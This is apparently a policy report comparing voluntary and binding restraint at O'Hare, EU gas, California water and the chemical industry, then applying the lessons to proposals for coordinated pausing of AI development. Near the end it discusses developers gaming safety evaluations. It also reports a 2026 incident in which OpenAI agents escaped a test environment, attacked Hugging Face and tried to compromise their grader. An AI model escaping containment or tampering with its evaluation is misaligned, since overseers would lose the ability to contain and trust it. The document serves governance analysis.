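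The order had no rule for reallocating arrivals that an airline was not using. When the FAA asked for suggestions, it received at least four incompatible proposals, according to *Operating Limitations at Chicago O'Hare International Airport* (2005), the March order that extended the cap. Two airlines wanted priority for those that had cut flights, and two others wanted it for those with few flights at the airport. The city of Chicago, which runs O'Hare, proposed a weighted lottery, and an association of charter and private operators wanted the spare capacity for unscheduled flights. Without a consensus, the FAA declined to reallocate unused arrivals to scheduled airlines. The FAA had moved from voluntary offers to binding limits without a coordination tier in between.

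The FAA later replaced the order with a regulation that kept the limit of 88 until 2008, when a new runway was about to open. O'Hare moved to Level 2 for the summer of 2009.

### What competitors may discuss

Airlines that agreed among themselves to cut flights could violate antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. In 2003 Congress provided a supervised alternative, section 41722 of title 49 of the US Code, which lets the transport secretary ask airlines to meet the head of the FAA about cutting peak-hour flights at a severely congested airport. The secretary must first find that the meeting would serve a serious transport need or bring an important public benefit.

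The law does not let airlines negotiate with each other. They must make their offers to the FAA. The FAA's *Operating Limitations at Chicago O'Hare International Airport, Notice of Meeting* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. At least 48 hours before the meeting, the FAA tells the airlines how many flights it wants to remove.
2. At the opening session, the FAA distributes the number of flights in each half hour, without showing which airline operates them.
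3. Each airline meets officials separately and offers to cancel or move a specific number of arrivals and departures.
4. The FAA combines the offers and gives all the airlines a new list of totals. If some periods are still too busy, it holds another round.
5. If general targets do not produce enough cuts, the FAA can give each airline its own confidential target.
6. The FAA issues a final order with limits for each airline.

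An airline's representatives may not discuss flight cuts, prices, markets served or marketing plans in front of another airline's representatives. They must also leave prices, markets served and marketing plans out of their offers to the FAA. The FAA may assure everyone that it is asking for proportional cuts, but may not reveal what it has asked of a particular competitor. It must publish a transcript within three business days of the meeting's end, so rivals can then read what each airline said.

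An airline may make its offer to cut flights depend on the FAA achieving a stated total reduction, but not on specific cuts by a rival. This protects the airline from giving up flights while everyone else keeps theirs, without requiring competitors to make an agreement. American and United had no such protection from other airlines' growth after their first cuts in 2004.

Airlines that take part have limited legal protection. Lawyers from the Justice Department's antitrust division can attend every session, and in March 2026 the department wrote that it was "not presently inclined" to take action against airlines that followed the procedure. That statement describes only one agency's current intentions, and the department reserved the right to prosecute violations.

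The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that Section 41722 authorises only the meeting and voluntary reductions, and that airlines face binding limits only if the FAA issues a separate order. The FAA issues such orders under its general authority over American airspace. In 2026, it announced before the meeting that it intended to issue one.

### What went wrong at Newark

The FAA imposed flight limits at Newark in 2008, replaced them with voluntary scheduling (Level 2 facilitation) in 2016, and imposed limits again in 2025. The 2025 crisis arose largely from causes other than voluntary scheduling, so the return of limits is weak evidence that such scheduling fails without a binding tier.

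Newark's schedule of more than 80 flights an hour became too large because the airport could temporarily handle fewer, not because airlines added flights. NJBIZ, a New Jersey business publication, lists the causes as runway construction, a shortage of air traffic controllers and technology failures. The FAA gives a similar explanation in its 2026 O'Hare order, including breakdowns in telecommunications.

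Scheduling still mattered. A loss of capacity would have caused less disruption if the schedule had more slack, and limits that continued after 2016 might have preserved some of that slack. But a stricter rule for airlines could not have trained controllers or repaired communication lines. The FAA both limited flights and ran the air traffic control system, so airlines had to cut flights partly because of the agency's own problems.

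The order that the FAA (2025) announced in June limited airlines to 34 arrivals and 34 departures an hour, and to 28 of each during weekend construction from September to December. The FAA also began adding three new telecommunications connections. In September it raised the normal total from 68 to 72 flights an hour and extended the limits to 24 October 2026 (FAA, 2025).

United had its best operational summer at Newark in 2025. NJBIZ credits the flight limits, better technology and more controllers, so it is impossible to tell how much the limits achieved alone. They did at least give the FAA time to deal with the other causes of disruption.

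### O'Hare again in 2026

O'Hare was still at Level 2 when airlines planned their flights for summer 2026. The FAA reviewed their submissions and approved schedules in November 2025, but airlines kept adding flights. By March, they had published more than 3,080 flights for the busiest days, about 15% more than the previous summer's peak of 2,680. They planned 133 flights for the half hour from 7:00 on 25 June, although the FAA considered only 84 manageable.

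The FAA shared responsibility with the airlines. It had approved the November schedules, which were already larger than the previous summer's, based on runway capacity. It later decided that construction had made taxiways and other ground areas the tighter limit. But Level 2 gives the FAA no way to stop airlines that publish additional flights without its approval.

The FAA proposed a daily limit of 2,800 flights and met the airlines on 4 March, but they did not reach an agreement. After studying the construction plans and the previous summer's delays, the FAA lowered its proposal to 2,608 and called a second meeting for 19 March.

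United's representatives used their opening session that day to challenge how the FAA planned to divide the cuts. According to the FAA's transcript, *Chicago O'Hare International Airport (ORD) Scheduling Reduction Meeting* (2026), one of them said they could not really discuss cuts until they had gone through this information. United had little reason to offer flights first, because the FAA had already promised an order that would spread the cuts proportionally. The choice of baseline therefore mattered more to United than any offer it might make.

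In April the FAA set the limit at 2,708 flights a day, 100 more than it had proposed, after the city of Chicago showed that construction would be less disruptive than in 2025. Each airline's share was proportional to its approved schedule for summer 2025. The limit was due to start on 17 May, but the FAA (2026) postponed it to 2 June because airlines had already assigned crews.

A large airline could face a penalty of up to $75,000 for each flight above its limit. Ten extra flights a day would cost up to $22.5 million over 30 days. For small businesses, the maximum was $16,630 a flight.

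United cut its planned departures for June to August by 13%, from 70,042 to 60,954, according to Aviation Week's *United Scales Back O'Hare Schedule Under FAA Limits*. Seats fell by only 7.6%, so United must have cancelled mainly flights on smaller aircraft or moved passengers to larger ones. A limit on flights does not restrict passenger numbers to the same extent.

The 2026 order also gave the FAA the power to set the limit, divide it among the airlines and penalise violations. Level 3 separates the first two jobs. Chicago objected that the FAA was setting capacity below what the airport had shown it could handle. It had made a similar complaint in 2005, when it wanted 92 arrivals an hour instead of 88.

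### Did airlines add flights to secure gates?

Airlines at O'Hare had another reason to fly more. Under a 2018 lease agreement, the city periodically redistributes gates according to how much each airline has flown. At the March meeting, United's representatives confirmed that the gates awarded in 2025 depended on flights in 2024. The Daily Herald (2026) reported that United gained five gates in that redistribution and that its competition with American then escalated.

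The best evidence that gates influenced United's schedule is a remark by its chief executive, Scott Kirby, which the FAA quoted in its order. In January 2026, he said United would add as many flights as it needed to avoid losing gates in Chicago. Dan Edwards, an assistant secretary of transportation, told United's representatives that the lease created a "perverse incentive" to schedule flights. The representatives objected that this had nothing to do with congestion and that the government should not interfere with airlines' business decisions, but in that exchange they did not deny that the incentive existed.

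The evidence about American is more circumstantial. American had the same lease and had announced its own expansion, so it had the same reason to add flights, but the order quotes no comparable statement from its management. Both airlines also had ordinary commercial reasons to grow at a major hub. The evidence supports the claim that United added flights partly because of gates, and makes the same claim plausible for American. It does not show how many of the 400 additional daily flights were due to the lease.

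Kirby's remark also suggests the competition was partly defensive. If one airline adds flights, its rival has to add some too or risk losing gates. Both can end up with roughly the same share of a more crowded airport.

### Flights outside the limits

A limit on some airlines leaves room for others to grow. The 2004 order did not restrict airlines from outside the United States and Canada, but they had only about 2.6% of peak-hour arrivals and their number had been stable. Unscheduled flights were a greater concern, so the FAA introduced a separate reservation system for them in 2005. In *Reservation System for Unscheduled Arrivals at Chicago's O'Hare International Airport*, the FAA explained that the benefits of the cap would disappear if some kinds of flights could increase while others could not.

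The cap did not simply move congestion to Midway, Chicago's other large airport, at least in the first months. The FAA found that scheduled weekday flights at Midway had fallen from 732 in August 2004 to 566 in March 2005.

In 2026, the FAA could not ask foreign airlines to join the cuts at O'Hare, because section 41722 applies only to American carriers. United complained that foreign airlines were announcing new flights while it had to give up some of its own. At Newark, United said, the FAA had frozen foreign airlines' schedules, and nobody could take over the capacity that United released. The O'Hare order partly addressed the complaint, since the FAA would reject new requests that exceeded the limit, but foreign airlines could still keep their existing flights without making cuts.

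American and United saw Independence Air as a free rider because it added flights in 2004 while they were cutting theirs. But freezing every airline's schedule would have protected American and United, which already had 88% of the flights. The August order dealt with this by allowing limited entry under the common cap. The voluntary agreement between the two airlines and the FAA could not do that, because it gave nobody the power to decide how many flights a third airline could add.

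### When the FAA intervenes

Section 41722 has no numerical trigger, so the FAA has to decide when an airport is severely congested and when a meeting is necessary. In 2004, it tried two rounds of voluntary cuts before the hourly cap, which began a year after the worst punctuality figures. The expiry date of the airlines' existing cuts helped force a decision, since everyone knew it in advance and could see what the airlines planned to do next.

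In 2026, the FAA considered and rejected waiting for the extra flights to cause delays, and acted on the published schedules instead. Even so, the summer season began on 29 March and the limit did not apply until 2 June. By then, airlines had arranged their crews and passengers had made travel plans.

Airlines have to publish flights to sell tickets, which gives the regulator months of warning. AI developers do not publish comparable schedules for their training runs, so a trigger that depended on planned runs would require them to report those plans.

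The FAA also has no numerical trigger for ending a limit. The 2026 order had an expiry date, and the FAA could raise the limit earlier if it found more capacity. The Justice Department considered it important for competition that the FAA announce publicly when restrictions had become less necessary. Otherwise, a temporary limit could keep protecting airlines' existing market shares after the congestion had ended.

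### The race for a baseline

Suppose two airlines each operated 100 flights last summer. One now plans 140 and the other 100, but the regulator limits the total to 200. If the regulator divides the limit in proportion to last summer's flights, each airline gets 100. If it uses planned flights instead, the first gets 117 and the second gets 83, so the second loses 17 flights because it did not plan to expand.

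United wanted the FAA to use the planned schedules for 2026 as the baseline. It argued that the summer 2025 figures did not reflect its additional gates and still included Southwest, which was leaving O'Hare. It also suggested using the schedules the FAA had approved in November, or adjusting the 2025 figures for the new distribution of gates. The FAA replied that a baseline of planned flights would encourage airlines to submit unrealistic schedules to improve their negotiating position, which could make another meeting necessary.

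The FAA's argument is convincing as a rule for future disputes, because an airline cannot add flights to a season that has ended. The FAA had also told airlines in October 2025 that the previous summer would determine their priority. But airlines may already have inflated their summer 2025 schedules, since those flights could count towards later gate awards. Edwards admitted at the meeting that he wished there were a cleaner starting point.

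A past baseline can also penalise an airline that has already cut back. Spirit, a low-cost airline, told the FAA that it had cut its O'Hare flights by about half since the peak of summer 2024. A 2025 baseline gave it no credit for flights it had dropped before then. The 2026 order avoided this problem for new cuts by letting airlines keep their priority for approved flights that they cancelled or moved under the FAA's process.

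That protection matters in any scheme that begins with voluntary restraint. If an AI developer expects regulators to divide computing power according to past use, it has a reason not to slow down before they set the baseline, because doing so could permanently reduce its share. A promise to count the computing power it gave up as past use would remove that reason, but only if the developer had an approved plan against which to measure the reduction.

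## Three other industries: European gas, Californian water and American chemicals

In 2022 the European Union (EU) asked its member states to cut gas use voluntarily, kept the power to make the cut compulsory, and guaranteed that earlier savings would count towards it. California tightened its drought rules step by step until every large urban water supplier had a binding target. American chemical companies ran a voluntary programme with no outside authority behind it.

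### The European gas target

By the summer of 2022, Russia had cut its gas deliveries to the EU to less than 30% of their 2016–2021 average. The European Commission estimated that a complete halt could leave the EU 30 billion cubic metres short and empty its storage by the end of the winter, according to the European Court of Auditors (2024).

The Council of the European Union, in which national governments vote on EU laws, responded in August. Its *Council Regulation on coordinated demand-reduction measures for gas* (2022) required each member state to use its best efforts to keep its gas consumption from August 2022 to March 2023 at least 15% below its average for the same months of the previous five years. Governments chose their own methods, and most ran information campaigns and limited heating in public buildings.

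The 15% cut would become mandatory if the Council declared a "Union alert". The Commission had to propose an alert if it saw a substantial risk of a severe shortage, or exceptionally high demand, that voluntary savings could not resolve. It also had to propose one if at least five national authorities that had already declared an alert at home requested it. This second trigger was more definite than the conditions for moving an airport to Level 3, because it depended on the number of requests. In both cases, the Council still had to agree before the cut became mandatory.

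Governments did know the size of the compulsory cut in advance, and they gained nothing by waiting. Suppose a country normally uses 10 units of gas a month, or 80 over the eight months. A 15% cut leaves it 68. If it saves nothing for the first four months, it has used 40 units and has 28 left, so it must cut by 30% for the remaining four, while a country that saved 15% from the start can continue at that rate.

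The regulation also contained exemptions:

- A country without a direct gas connection to another member state was exempt from the mandatory cut. The European Court of Auditors lists Ireland, Malta and Cyprus as unconnected to the EU gas grid.
- A country with limited export connections could lower its target by 8 percentage points, to 7%, if it was already using them almost fully and its terminals for liquefied gas were ready to send gas on to others.
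- A country could leave out gas that its industry used as a raw material, and receive credit for having filled its storage ahead of schedule.
- A country facing an electricity crisis could temporarily save less.

Two of these exemptions depended on whether the gas a country saved could reach anyone else. Governments claimed the exemptions themselves and sent the Commission their evidence. If the Commission disagreed, it could only issue an opinion.

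Enforcement of the mandatory cut would have been equally mild. Governments reported their savings every two months, and the Commission would have asked any country that fell behind for a plan, then commented on it. The regulation set no fines, but it did discourage free riding. EU law entitles a country that runs short of gas to ask its neighbours for some, and the Commission had to demand a plan for further savings from any country that did so.

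### How much the gas target achieved

EU gas consumption between August 2022 and March 2023 was 18% below the five-year average. The Council never declared an alert, judging by the wording of a Commission statement in Kurzy.cz's *Commission recommends that Member States continue saving gas to secure supplies*.

High prices explain part of this result, but the auditors found it difficult to say how much. They had already cut consumption by 10.4% in the year to August 2022, before the Council adopted the target. That figure and the 18% cover different periods, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but the earlier fall shows that consumers were cutting back without a target. Prices then peaked at more than €320 per megawatt-hour on 26 August. They were still about twice their normal level the following March, according to the European Commission's *Review on the functioning of Regulation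 (EU) 2022/1369* (2023). Some factories used less gas because they shut down.

The Commission attributed about one sixth of the savings between August and December to mild weather. If that share held for the whole period, weather accounted for 3 of the 18 percentage points, and without it the EU would only just have reached its target.

Differences between countries are weak evidence that the threat of a mandatory cut mattered. Of the 26 member states that use gas, 20 had cut consumption by at least 15% by January, and Poland, Slovenia and Spain narrowly missed that target. Ireland saved only 0.3% and Malta's consumption rose by 12.1%, and neither country would have had to make the mandatory cut. But two countries are too few to establish that the threat mattered, and both had less reason to save because they could not pass gas on to their neighbours. Consumption also rose by 4.6% in Slovakia,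 which did have a gas connection to its neighbours, although the Commission flagged that figure.

A badly chosen trigger could easily have made the cut mandatory unnecessarily, because EU savings varied widely from month to month. They were 13.5% in August, 14% in September and 12.4% in December, but about 25% in October and November. A rule that made the cut mandatory after any month below 15% would have taken effect immediately, even though total savings over the period were 19.2%.

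The Commission found its own monitoring too coarse to show which savings would last, because reports came only every two months and had no reliable breakdown by sector. It still recommended extending the scheme, because it projected that storage would otherwise reach only 69 billion cubic metres by the end of October 2023, short of the required 89.4 billion. The Council extended the target for a year and kept the possibility of an alert, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Council formally adopts 15% gas demand reduction target*. When the extension was about to expire in March 2024, the Commission proposed replacing it with a non-binding recommendation.

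### How California divided a 25% cut

In California, each stricter step came with a new emergency decision. Governor Jerry Brown proclaimed a drought emergency in January 2014, and the State Water Board introduced its first statewide conservation requirements that July. In March 2015 the board banned certain irrigation practices and ordered all urban suppliers to restrict outdoor watering. On 1 April the governor ordered a statewide 25% cut in urban use of drinking water. The public had until the morning of 4 May to comment on the draft rules, and the board adopted them the next day.

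California already had binding rules on outdoor watering before the governor's order of April 2015, which the board's press release (State Water Board, 2015) describes as the first in the state's history to require all residents to conserve water. Comparing water use before and after the order therefore cannot isolate the effect of moving from voluntary to compulsory savings. California is more useful as an example of how to divide and measure a cut.

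The order covered 411 urban suppliers, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The State Water Board assigned each supplier a cut of between 4% and 36%, as its *Implementing 25% Conservation Statewide* explains. The percentage depended on how much water residents had used per person between July and September 2014. A uniform cut of 25% would have been hardest on places that already used little water.

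The board wanted most of the savings to come from gardens. On average, half of residential water is used outdoors, and in some places up to 80%, according to *State Water Board Adopts 25 Percent Mandatory Water Conservation Regulation* (Maven's Notebook, 2015). Communities whose use was close to what people need indoors received small targets.

Unlike the proportional cuts at O'Hare, which preserved each airline's share, California's method made heavy users give up a larger percentage. Suppliers whose customers had already stopped watering their lawns by the summer of 2014 had lower use per person, so they could receive a smaller target. Because that summer had ended, no supplier could raise its water use to influence its target. But high use per person is a crude sign of waste, since a lawn in a hot inland town needs more water than one on the coast.

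Every month, the board compared each supplier's water use with the same month of an earlier year. It judged compliance on total savings since June 2015, according to WaterWorld's *State Water Board Adopts Extended Emergency Water Conservation Regulation*. Suppose a supplier with a 20% target normally delivers 100 units in July and 50 in January. It saves 24 units in July but only 6 in January, which is 12%. Over the two months it has saved 30 of 150 units, or 20%, so it has met its target. The board could spot within a month or two that a supplier was falling behind, without penalising it for one bad month.

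The targets applied to suppliers, although households and businesses decide how much water they use. The rules were due to end in February 2016, but the board extended them because many reservoirs and groundwater basins were still depleted.

### Responsible Care

American chemical companies started Responsible Care in October 1989, largely to repair their reputation. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) explains that most people did not distinguish between companies, so one company's accident hurt the reputation of all of them.

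The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade association, made participation a condition of membership. Its six codes specified more than 100 management practices but not the results companies had to achieve. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste but didn't specify their size, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

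Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outside check was required. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by the time of the study. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law often restricts how competitors may punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

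King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used reports on toxic emissions that American factories must file with the federal government. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996.

The researchers first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, based on the amount at which a company must report a spill. One pound of a chemical with a one-pound limit counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a chemical with a 5,000-pound limit. For each branch of the industry and each year, they then estimated the emissions E* to expect from a plant of size s:

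E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

The coefficients α, β₁ and β₂ come from the data. A plant's score was its actual emissions minus E*, so a positive score meant the plant polluted more than was typical for its size and products. King and Lenox averaged these scores for each company, giving larger plants more weight, and measured how much the average improved from one year to the next.

Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. But when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. This test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. The study gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care made members improve faster, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

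The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed this progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

### Later studies of Responsible Care

King and Lenox's comparison could also make the programme look worse than it was, because companies that found it hard to reduce pollution may have joined to get help. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this by looking at each company's other plants. If local pressure on a plant in New Jersey leads its owner to join Responsible Care, the owner's plant in Louisiana joins too, for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. The correction works only if cleaner methods at one plant do not make it much cheaper to reduce pollution at another.

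Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared their results with and without the correction and concluded that companies that struggled to reduce pollution did tend to join. Uncorrected comparisons therefore made the programme look worse than it was, but even the corrected results were unfavourable. In the published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), they estimate that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants between 1988 and 2001. Pollution at all the plants in the study fell by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel roughly four years of reductions.

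These results concern only pollution, and the programme may have had other benefits. There is some evidence that members had fewer accidents, although the size of the difference depends heavily on the statistical method.

King and Lenox suspected that the programme needed sanctions from "informed outsiders". The association adopted part of this idea by requiring members to obtain third-party certification from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. An outside check may achieve little if the auditor examines a company's management system rather than its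 emissions.

The American nuclear industry offers a contrast. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who considered the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, highly successful. The institute twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The regulator's power was one advantage, but the institute also had fewer members, and regulation limited competition between them.

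### Triggers, measurement and who bears the cost

| | European gas | Californian water | American chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next tier | Mandatory 15% cut, with a written trigger | New emergency orders | None |
| Measurement | Every two months, for each country | Every month, for each supplier | Yearly emissions reports and self-assessments |
| Cost of doing nothing | High gas bills and a possible shortage at home | Emptier reservoirs | Mostly borne by others, apart from damage to the industry's reputation |

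The European trigger removed the advantage of waiting, but its effect on behaviour is hard to detect. Governments may have saved gas to avoid an alert, or high prices may have cut demand enough to make an alert unnecessary. The threat was also mild, since the mandatory target was the same 15% as the voluntary one and carried no fines. Europe's success is therefore weak evidence that a written trigger would work where restraint requires a large sacrifice.

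Public measurement was not enough. The chemical companies' emissions were on record every year, but researchers had to do a good deal of work to compare the companies fairly. Responsible Care also set no numerical target for judging a company. In California, each supplier had a percentage to meet, and the board could see every month whether the supplier was on course.

The largest difference is probably who is harmed when nobody acts. A country that wastes gas during a shortage pays more for its imports and risks running out, whereas a chemical company's pollution mostly harms the people living nearby. The company suffers mainly through damage to the industry's reputation, and King and Lenox note that a trade association can protect that reputation by influencing public opinion instead of reducing pollution.

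Of the three groups, only the chemical companies compete directly for customers, as AI developers do. A company that spends money on cleaner production while its rivals do not may have to charge more or accept lower profits. A country that saves gas lowers its own import bill even if its neighbours save nothing.

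## Coordinated pausing: a 2023 design with four degrees of obligation

An AI developer that stops a training run because its model looks dangerous bears the cost alone, and its competitors may still build something similar. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposed that developers stop together. Whenever one of them found a sufficiently dangerous capability in a model, all frontier developers would pause related work until they had analysed the capability and put adequate safeguards in place. It was one of the first detailed proposals to set out increasing degrees of obligation for AI developers.

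A failed test triggers the pause. Earlier in 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published an open letter calling for a temporary halt that was not linked to any test. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% thought AI companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey statement did not cover pausing because of a competitor's model.

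The four versions of the scheme rely respectively on public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor and a legal duty. Alaga and Schuett regard public pressure as an intermediate solution and think the law should eventually require pauses, so developers could move from one version to the next. The scheme sets no trigger for this, and they expect only that the stricter versions will become more feasible as public pressure grows. They also acknowledge that no empirical evidence yet supports the benefits they describe.

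### The five steps

1. **Testing.** Developers or outside specialists test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as exploiting software vulnerabilities, developing biological weapons or manipulating people. A model fails if it is too good at these things.
2. **Individual pause.** The developer of a failed model stops training it, and stops developing and releasing similar models.
3. **Notification and coordinated pause.** Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
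4. **Investigation.** The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use.
5. **Resumption.** Work restarts once the model reaches a safety threshold.

The pause also covers models already on the market. Developers would restrict access to any that resemble the failed one. They could not do this once people had downloaded a model, so participants would have to stop releasing frontier models for download. They would also stop publishing related research, so that outsiders could not use it to reproduce the capability. Alaga and Schuett are less certain that developers should stop doing the research itself.

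The safety threshold for ending a pause could be higher than the danger threshold that started it. A model might have to pass harder and more varied tests than the one it failed, since a developer could otherwise adjust the model until it just passed. Whoever decides whether to end the pause would still need discretion, because no test result can settle whether a developer understands a capability well enough.

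A pause doesn't involve dividing a limited quantity, so developers don't have to argue about baselines as the airlines did at O'Hare. But it can affect developers very unevenly. A developer in the middle of an expensive run has thousands of chips to redirect, while one that has just released a model may lose little if it can continue selling it. Alaga and Schuett cite earlier advice that developers should plan other work for their chips in case of a pause and avoid promising release dates.

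### One failed test and four developers

Suppose developer A is halfway through a 100-day training run when its model breaks into a well-protected computer network during a test. Developer B is training a model of about the same size. Developer C finished a similar model last month and is selling access to it. Developer D is four months behind the others and has a smaller model. What happens next depends on who has the following jobs:

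| Version | Runs the tests | Notifies the others | Enforces the pause | Permits resumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Developers, outside testers or both | Anyone can read the published results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Contract | An outside auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
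| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal duty | An outside auditor | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

In the **public pressure** version, developers make no commitments. The public expects them to test their models and publish the results before releasing a model or related research. Outside researchers can then raise concerns, and each developer decides whether to pause and for how long.

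A may keep its failed test secret on day 50, since it is not about to release anything. B, C and D could continue for seven more weeks without knowing about it. If an employee of A leaked the result, A would probably have to stop, and journalists might ask B and C about their models, but D might escape attention and carry on.

Alaga and Schuett consider this the most feasible version because it needs no contract or law, and because public expectations can change quickly after an incident. But they would prefer any of the others. Money, prestige or national interests may outweigh public pressure, and a single developer that ignores it might be enough to cause severe harm.

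**A contract among developers.** Developers sign a contract obliging each of them to have its models tested by a third party, report failures to the other signatories and pause when any signatory's model fails. They monitor one another, and an independent arbitrator, such as a panel of experts, settles disputes.

On day 50, A notifies the others. B stops its run and C restricts access to its model. If C insists that its model is too different to count, the arbitrator decides. The four developers then have to agree on when to resume. A, B and C all lose money while they wait, so none of them has a commercial reason to extend the pause. D may have one if its smaller model is exempt, because a longer pause would give it more time to catch up.

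Each developer could instead sign a contract with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Members would report failed tests to the Forum and pause whenever it told them that another member's model had failed. The Forum would not test models itself. Alaga and Schuett thought this arrangement might avoid the antitrust problems of a direct agreement between competitors, and recommended making a pausing commitment a condition of membership. Responsible Care had a similar membership rule, but the chemical association had not expelled members for breaking it.

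Alaga and Schuett prefer a contract to public pressure because a contract is legally binding. They doubt developers would sign one, though, and think democratic institutions should be involved if a model seriously threatens public safety.

In the **mutual auditor** version, all the developers hire the same auditor to test every frontier model they develop. They agree in advance to pause if the auditor reports that any participant's model has failed, and to resume only with its permission.

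On day 50, the auditor tells A to stop and warns B, C and D. Since it also has access to their models, it could run the same test on each within days. If D's model cannot break into the network, the auditor has some evidence for letting D continue. A doesn't have to reveal anything directly to its competitors, and none of the four can end the pause by outvoting the others.

Alaga and Schuett place this version close to the "sweet spot" between desirability and feasibility. A single auditor would apply the same tests and thresholds to every developer, with less bias than a developer testing its own model. It could also check, at least partly, whether developers were pausing. It would test the models themselves, whereas the certifiers of Responsible Care examined management systems.

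But a pause could cost developers millions or even billions of dollars. They might accept an auditor with so much power only if they trusted it, its tests were objective and their main competitors took part. Alaga and Schuett concede that even these conditions might not be enough. The tests can also be dangerous, because the auditor tries to bring out harmful behaviour. In 2023, only ARC Evals, which later became METR, seemed capable of doing the job.

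Developers could also use different auditors and all pause if a model fails any auditor's tests. The developers would not have to agree on a single auditor, and a wider range of tests might reveal more dangers. But the auditors would have to agree on what counts as failure across different tests.

In the **legal duty** version, a law requires developers to hire outside auditors, pause when a model fails and notify a regulator immediately. The regulator can investigate and impose fines. It also decides when work may resume, on the auditor's recommendation.

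A reports its result on day 50, and the regulator contacts B, C and D. Alaga and Schuett write that the regulator asks the other developers to suspend similar work, but they also make the regulator responsible for enforcing the pause. A law would have to specify whether B may refuse. If it may, the binding tier applies only to the developer that reported a problem, which gives developers a reason not to look for problems.

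Alaga and Schuett expect this version to achieve the highest compliance, and it is the only one in which a democratically legitimate body decides. They want governments to adopt it eventually, but legislation takes time, companies may lobby for weaker rules, and a regulator may be reluctant to enforce them against an important industry. In the meantime, regulators could try to use their existing powers to enforce a pause, or a government could license private auditors and let them order one.

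### Thresholds and similar models

Alaga and Schuett do not define the danger threshold, although they call it one of the most important parts of the scheme. The threshold has to be high, because pausing is so disruptive that it should be rare. But if it is too high, dangerous models will not trigger a pause. Until someone sets a threshold, developers cannot estimate how often they would have to pause if they joined.

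A threshold that is too high could also remove developers' own interest in pausing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a game in which two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, from a full stop to maximum speed. Equally capable firms both pause when their capabilities are slightly above the safe level, but race once they are well beyond it. If models fail a test only when they are far beyond the safe level, developers could therefore no longer be relied on to pause voluntarily, at least when they are equally capable.

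The scheme also doesn't define a "similar" model. Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing architecture, size, training data or computing power, but these criteria can conflict. B's model may be the same size as A's but have different training data, and D's may be much smaller but use the same method that made A's model good at hacking. A narrow definition would let B continue towards the same capability, while a broad one would make every developer stop because of a problem that only A has.

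Competitors could not easily apply either definition themselves, since developers keep training details secret. This is another reason to prefer an auditor or regulator with access to all the models. Such a body could test them directly for the dangerous capability instead of inferring the danger from their size or design. But testing an unfinished model shows only what it can do now, and B's model might develop the same capability two weeks later, so the auditor would have to repeat the test as B's run progressed.

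### Cheating and catching up

Developers might train their models to pass the tests without making the models safe. Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping the test questions and parts of the method secret, and using long tests in which human testers change their approach as they go. Testers also have to check that the model they examined is the one the developer releases. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4, the audited version differed from the released one. An auditor could compare digital fingerprints of the two versions, but developers often update models after release, so one check would not be enough.

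By 2026, testers had to protect their tests from the models as well as from developers, the only source of manipulation Alaga and Schuett had considered. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, recounts that in July of that year hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to compromise the system that was grading them.

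A developer that has fallen behind, such as D, might want to trigger a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett mention this risk when discussing the use of several auditors, but offer no specific remedy. Using a single auditor would at least prevent D from choosing the auditor most likely to fail its model. But D could also gain from a pause it didn't trigger. If a 60-day pause stops A, B and C while D's smaller model is exempt, D could cut its four-month gap to about two months. Making D pause as soon as it reached the others' level of capability would stop it from overtaking them, but not from catching up.

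Leading developers could also abuse the scheme by dishonestly triggering a pause to delay competitors. Alaga and Schuett reply that developers should conduct tests transparently, so that other researchers can check their purpose, and that whistleblowers would make such a plan risky because several teams would have to cooperate. But this transparency conflicts with keeping the tests secret to prevent cheating. An auditor could resolve part of this conflict by showing the full test to a few independent reviewers but not to the developers.

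A developer might also decide to pay the penalty and continue training. Suppose a 60-day pause would cost B $10 million a day, or $600 million. If the contract sets a single penalty of $200 million, B saves $400 million by breaking the contract. A penalty of $15 million for each day of training would come to $900 million over the 60 days, so pausing would be cheaper. The FAA's penalty per flight at O'Hare followed the same principle.

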